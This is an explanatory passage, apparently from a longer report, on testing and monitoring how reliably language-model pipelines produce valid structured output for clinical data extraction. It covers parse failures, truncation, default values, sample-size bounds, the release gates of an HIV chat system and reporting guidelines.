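*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tests how well models find and label medical terms. It scores an unparseable output as if the model had found no terms. This affected only 19 of about 24,700 outputs from the models with extra training on the task.

Truncation was much more common. When the output limit was 900 tokens, software had to repair 2,233 of 11,691 replies because they had been cut short. With higher limits, it repaired 92. Any terms the model had not yet written when it reached the limit would also count as absent. Each setting produced nine complete failures, so counting failures alone would not have revealed the difference.

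The German radiotherapy study by Nachbar and colleagues shows how to keep defaults apart from wrong values. Llama 3.1 8B filled in up to 61 fields for each of 100 patients with prostate cancer. The researchers developed the prompts on 90 patients and tested them on the other ten. They sorted every comparison with the existing study forms into six groups:

| Existing form | Model | 90 development patients | 10 test patients |
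|---|---|---|---|
| Specific value | Same value | 75.2% | 79% |
| Specific value | Different value | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Specific value | Default | 1.5% | 2% |
| Default | Default | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Default | Specific value | 2.1% | 3% |
| Not filled in | Specific value | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The overall agreement for the development patients, 83.6%, counts fields where the model and the form had the same specific value as well as fields where both had the default. When the form had a specific value, the model agreed 88.7% of the time. Most of its errors on those fields were wrong values, which are harder to notice than a default.

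The groups also exposed gaps in the reference data. For 24 development patients, the form had no date for the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. The notes contained the date for 23 of them, and the model gave it correctly for 14. Plain accuracy scoring would have counted all 14 as errors.

Even this careful scheme missed a default date, 1 January 1901, which was one of the 24 dates that the model supposedly added. The scheme also has no group for outputs that fail to parse. One would be useful, because a date missing from the note and an unreadable reply need different fixes.

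### Whether to exclude failures

The best argument for excluding failed outputs is that it separates reasoning from formatting. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% end to end in the risk-of-bias benchmark, but all 626 of its outputs parsed, so invalid JSON can't explain the score. If Huang and colleagues had counted failures as wrong without listing them, a reader couldn't have ruled out that explanation. This matters to a developer choosing a model, because a few lines of code can remove a code fence but can't fix poor reasoning.

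Excluding failed outputs can make comparisons unfair, though. If one model fails on the hardest notes and another answers them badly, the first is scored on easier notes. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, a study of 5,939 patients. Some records were too long for some of the five models, so the researchers scored each field only on patients whose records every model could process. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure performance on the patients with the longest records, whom a real registry would still have to include.

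The main objection to exclusion is that a deployed system has to handle every patient. Fuchs and colleagues counted invalid values as incorrect, and they point out that cleaning up even an accurate model's outputs can take staff a lot of work. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a similar rule for unclear test results, called "intention to diagnose", which counts them as false negatives in patients who have the disease and false positives in those who don't. Mukherjee and colleagues' recalculation follows the same rule.

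Counting every invalid response as wrong treats a missing value like a false one, even though a blank that a person can fill in is safer for a registry than an invented date. In the cancer registry study, the most common invalid response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two GPT-OSS models was no value at all, often with an explanation that the record had too little information. When these models couldn't establish an exact date, they typically gave the year or month. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B were more likely to guess. Because a guess is sometimes right, this way of scoring can reward guessing.

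Epstein's scoring reports declined answers separately from confident errors, because software can send a declined question to a person. The same reasoning applies to a loud failure, provided that someone receives it. If the pipeline records "absent" instead, the failure becomes a silent deviation.

Researchers can report accuracy on the parsed outputs alongside coverage and the share of all cases with a correct answer. They should split coverage by true status where the reference labels allow it, because the overall figure can hide a difference between groups. In the thousand notes, coverage is 95% overall but 85% for patients with the condition and 97.5% for the rest. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes tables that divide inconclusive results by true status.

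### How often studies say what they did

No review seems to have counted how many clinical studies of language models report their failed outputs. Diagnostic research has a poor record of reporting unclear results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* covers 114 diagnostic accuracy studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% explained how they handled such results.

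In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for judging medical question-answering studies. They want researchers to report when a model gave no response or a question was too long for it, and to discuss how this could have affected the results.

Only 35% of the 137 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reported how many queries the researchers had made. Without that number, a reader who learns that ten replies failed can't tell whether the failure rate was one in ten or one in a thousand.

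## Testing and monitoring format reliability before and after deployment

A published failure rate applies only to the configuration tested. A hospital with a different model, prompt or parser has to measure its own. It also needs more than one failure rate, because a pipeline can fail at several points that need different fixes.

### Five separate measurements

Suppose a hospital runs its medication pipeline three times on each of 500 notes, and doctors have written the correct list for every note. Five figures describe the outcome. The results here are invented, and the first four come from the first run:

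| Measure | What to count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw validity | Replies that pass a strict parser and the validator exactly as the model wrote them | 430 (86%) |
| Validity after repair | Outputs that pass after all repairs and re-asks | 490 (98%) |
| Coverage | Notes with a usable answer, neither invalid nor an abstention | 475 (95%) |
| Content accuracy over all inputs | Notes whose final record is correct | 440 (88%) |
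| Agreement across runs | Notes with the same final record in all three runs | 455 (91%) |

Repairs made 60 outputs valid, and someone should compare these with the raw replies. Of the 490 valid outputs, 15 are abstentions such as "unclear". An empty list for a patient who takes nothing counts as an answer, not an abstention. Of the remaining 475 usable answers, 35 are wrong. These are silent deviations, which a test would miss if it reported only that 98% of outputs were valid.

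Agreement needs no reference answers, so the hospital can also measure it on live notes. It is weak evidence of accuracy, since if a model makes the same mistake every time, its outputs still agree perfectly.

Checking content takes clinicians' time, but software can check format overnight. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest screening configurations automatically first, so that clinicians review only those that reliably keep the format.

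The test notes must be new to the people who wrote the prompt. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for studies of medical language models, warns that developers who know the test set may write prompts that favour it, even if they never use its notes as examples.

### Inputs that cannot satisfy the template

A random sample may contain few of the notes that cause padding or broken quotes, so the hospital should write some. For the prompt that asks for exactly three current medications, each with a quote, useful cases include these:

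| Note | Right result | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Names no medication | An empty list | An invented drug |
| Names two current drugs and one the patient has stopped | A list of two | Padding |
| Names eight current drugs | A list of eight | Missing drugs, especially late in the note |
| "Medications unchanged since last visit" | No drug, and a flag for a person to review | A drug or quote that isn't in the note |
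| Contains 5'11" and a patient's words in quotation marks | Complete quotes, with the inner marks escaped | Unreadable JSON, or a quote that stops early |
| Gives a dose in mg/kg/hour | The same unit, or a flag | A different unit that the schema allows |
| Much longer than usual | A complete list, or a reported failure | A shortened list that looks complete |

Before testing any model, the hospital should write out the correct result for each case as JSON and run it through the validator. The three-drug schema rejects the correct results for the first three notes and has no field for the flag in the fourth. The hospital can find these faults in an afternoon without running a model, and it should fix them before attributing any failures to one.

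If the developers then add a line to the prompt allowing fewer items, they should rerun the eight-drug note, because that line can also make models leave out true items.

The results on these notes need their own table. The hospital chose the notes for their difficulty, so the results show which errors can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary work.

### How many notes a test needs

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a pipeline fails on a share *p* of notes, the chance that it handles *n* independent notes without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

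(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

With an enforced format, Yang and colleagues had no invalid outputs on 70 notes, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/70, or 4.3%. A pipeline that fails on one note in a hundred would pass a test of that size about half the time (0.99^70 = 49%). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital needs about 3,000 notes with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need roughly 4,750 notes.

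The bound also applies only to notes like those in the sample. Half of the 70 notes were surgical, so the bound for surgical notes alone is 3/35, or 8.6%. Yang and colleagues excluded incomplete notes, which a live system would receive.

#### Why repeated runs are not new notes

Each model edited every note three times, which gave 210 valid outputs per model with the enforced format. The study's own prompt-only results show that a second run on a note is less informative than a run on a new one, so dividing 3 by 210 to get a tighter bound of 1.4% is not justified.

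In those runs, about 20% of Mistral's outputs were still invalid after a retry, and some notes were hard for this configuration. Of the 70 notes, 17 failed at least once in three runs and ten failed every time. If the failures had been independent, about 34 notes would have failed at least once, and probably no more than one would have failed every time.

These counts imply a correlation of about 0.8 between runs on the same note. A standard correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per note and ρ is the correlation:

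210 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 81.

The 210 outputs therefore contain about as much information as 81 separate notes. Outputs from the same note might be more or less correlated with an enforced format, so it is safer to use the number of notes, 70, as the sample size. Outputs from different notes about one patient can also be correlated, especially if staff copy text from one note to the next.

Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a retry is likely to help. A note that fails once in three runs may succeed on the next attempt, but the ten notes that failed every time need a different prompt or an enforced format.

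Repeat runs should take place close together. For *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (2026), researchers queried each model once per case in February 2026. When they revised the paper months later, they decided against adding repeat runs because the companies might have changed the models in the meantime. Any difference could then have come from an update instead of random variation.

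#### Five steps at 99%

A pipeline may have to convert a document, generate a reply, parse it, match drug names to codes and write the result to a database. If each of these five steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all five work for

0.99^5 = 95.1%

of notes. Of every 1,000 notes, about 49 fail somewhere. To get 99% overall, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

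Failures may not be independent. The pipeline could still handle 99% of notes if the same difficult notes break every step, but it handles 95% if each step fails on different notes.

Testing the whole pipeline together avoids this uncertainty and needs fewer notes. Suppose the hospital tests each of the five steps separately on 70 notes and sees no failures. Each step's true reliability could still be as low as 95.7%, which multiplies to 80% across all five. If the same 70 notes pass through the entire pipeline without a failure, the lower bound for the whole pipeline is 95.7%.

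### Release gates in four HIV programmes

Audere, a non-profit that makes health software, tests complete configurations in this way. *A Deployed Framework for Structured Clinical Extraction from Multi-Turn Health Conversations* (Gupta, Mbatuegwu and colleagues, 2027) describes its system for turning patient chats into structured records. Four HIV programmes in South Africa and Zimbabwe use the system, and together they have served more than 170,000 people.

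Chats are harder to extract from than a finished note, because a patient may correct an earlier answer several messages later. The product also calls a model four times for each message: to summarise the conversation, extract data, choose software functions to run, and write the reply. If each call worked 99% of the time, all four would work for 96% of messages, but all 40 calls in a ten-message conversation would work only 67% of the time. (These rates are an illustration, not Audere's figures.)

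The model fills in schemas that draw on 137 possible fields. Ordinary code then derives any value that follows from another by a fixed clinical rule. Each field is validated separately, so the programme keeps the rest of the record when one value is bad.

Audere chooses candidate models with a benchmark of 398 conversations annotated by counsellors and clinicians. Before a configuration goes live, a release gate tests it on 134 scenarios from 14 clinical categories, running each scenario several times. Ordinary code checks the record's contents. A second model assesses only behaviour that depends on the conversation, and the researchers check those assessments too.

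The benchmark's overall score did not reliably reflect performance on the most critical fields. The model already in use and its chosen replacement had almost the same overall score, but checking the critical fields separately revealed a problem with omitted HIV status. When the researchers reran the benchmark with a later configuration, the older model got worse on those fields while the new one stayed stable, and the overall score again did not show the difference.

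The gate also covered the fallback, a model from another company that takes over when the main one is unavailable. Across 356 matched combinations of scenario and programme, the main model passed about 30 more than the fallback, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The fallback recorded an HIV status unsupported by the conversation 20 times, compared with once for the main model. A hospital that tests only its main model would not discover such a difference until an outage.

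Written guidance in the prompt also mattered. The stable-pass rate, presumably the share of tests passed on every repeat, was 87.3% with both guardrails and field descriptions and 63.9% with neither. Even with both, about one test in eight did not pass reliably, so whoever runs such a gate has to decide which failures should block a release.

Gupta and colleagues found errors in the gate when they compared the judging model's verdicts with direct checks of the records. The errors were in the test specifications, the evidence given to the judge, the comparison rules and the judge's own verdicts. Correcting them didn't change which model performed best. The scenarios are designed tests, so their pass rates don't show how often the live system makes errors with patients.

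### When to test again

A change to any part of the configuration can change the results, but not every change requires new outputs:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Parser, repair code or validator | Run the stored raw replies through the new code |
| Schema in the prompt or decoder | Generate new outputs for the whole test set |
| Model version, prompt wording, message layout or decoder settings | Generate new outputs for the whole test set |
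| A new ward, language or type of note | Test a new sample of notes |

If new parser code would re-ask on different replies, the stored replies aren't enough, and the developers have to run the model again.

Yang and colleagues' test of message layout showed that small changes to a prompt can matter. Park and colleagues describe a radiology study in which changing "Calculate" to "Determine" in a request for a liver-imaging category substantially changed the output.

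A schema that suits one model may not suit the model that replaces it. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, extracted clinical data with GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Scout and found that the best amount of schema to provide depended on the model. Their top result, an F1 score of 80.4%, came from GPT-5.2 with the full schema. A team that shortened its schema to help one model should revisit that decision when it switches models.

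The model can also change without any action by the hospital. Park and colleagues note that a chat service labelled "gpt-4o" could be running the May, August or November 2024 version without telling users. Pinning an exact version, where the vendor allows it, lets the hospital plan when the model changes.

To compare an old configuration with a new one, the hospital should run both on the same notes and count only the notes where one passes and the other fails. Suppose the new configuration fails on eight notes that the old one passed, and the old one fails on one that the new one passed. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the new configuration is worse, even if both pass on more than 95% of notes.

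### What to log in use

Once the pipeline is live, no one has reference answers for the incoming notes. Logs can still reveal many problems:

| Log entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Raw reply, and why generation stopped | Truncation, and what the model wrote before any repair |
| Each repair or re-ask, with the values before and after | Worsening format, or repairs that change content |
| Number of items in each list | Padding, if many lists are exactly as long as the minimum |
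| Each default, and whether the model or the code supplied it | Failures that look like findings |
| Each quote that failed the verbatim check | Invented evidence, poor copying or damaged source text |
| Exact version of every part of the configuration | Which change came just before a problem |

The test results provide a baseline for monitoring. If 2% of records had a default value in testing and the hospital processes 500 notes a week, it should expect about ten such records each week. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in fewer than 1% of weeks, so 20 is a sensible threshold for investigation.

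A rise in format deviations may come from the notes instead of the model, for instance when a clinic adopts a new template. Running a small fixed set of notes every week helps tell the two apart. If results on the fixed set also change, something in the configuration has probably changed.

If a record is valid and its quote is real, a wrong value won't show up in the logs, so a person has to read a random sample of outputs beside their notes. The 3/*n* rule also applies here. If the reader checks 300 records and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. The logs need the same protection as the notes because the raw replies contain patient data.

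### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several checklists specify what researchers should report about medical language models, but they differ in how much they ask about output format.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items. Researchers following it should report the model's version, generation settings, the date on which they ran a closed model, and the results of any model update. They should also describe the initial and post-processed output, which would cover a repair step. No item mentions schemas, parse failures or the number of invalid outputs. An item on omitted data could include dropped outputs, but it doesn't mention them. Reliability in deployment is outside the guideline's stated scope. Gallifant and colleagues plan regular updates, so later versions may differ.

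The checklist by Park and colleagues is stricter about versions and repeated runs. Its items include the number of attempts, the method for combining several answers, and an analysis of how consistent they were. It too has no item on parsing or invalid outputs, so a study could satisfy every item without reporting that a tenth of the replies were unreadable.

Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed guidance on format in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, published in February. They ask researchers to state the output format and which of four levels of control they used: none, instructions in the prompt, control during generation, or checks afterwards. They also ask how researchers enforced the schema and what further validation they did. These items separate formats requested only in the prompt from enforced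 ones, a distinction many clinical papers don't make. No item specifically covers how many outputs failed the schema, though researchers could report that number under a later item on failure analysis. Other items cover rejection filters, differences between model versions, changes over time, and monitoring.

A vendor may withdraw or alter a hosted model after a study ends. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends keeping transcripts of inputs and outputs where possible, or a fixed set of representative outputs, so that readers can still interpret the findings. It also recommends that researchers disclose when a vendor doesn't guarantee a stable version.

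Better checklists help only if researchers use them. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) reviews eight chatbot studies. None reported its prompts in full, and only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models. Extraction studies may do better, but readers can't tell which format constraints a model received without seeing the full prompt.

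### What the American regulator asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its main provision for changing AI is the predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can submit this plan with its original application, then make the authorised changes without submitting another application.

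In the notice announcing its final guidance, FDA (2024) recommends that a predetermined change control plan describe the intended modifications and how they will be developed, validated and implemented. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2024) reports that the final guidance added a section on version control. FDA issued the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

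The notice's summary of the recommendations covers modifications in general and doesn't mention output formats, schemas or parsers. A manufacturer that expects to replace its model could submit a test plan like the one above as its validation method. It would be wise to include the parser and the repair code in that plan, since a change to either can alter the record a doctor sees even when the model stays the same.

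A pipeline that only fills a research registry may not count as a medical device. In that case, the hospital or research group has to decide for itself which changes require a new test and who can stop a release that fails it.
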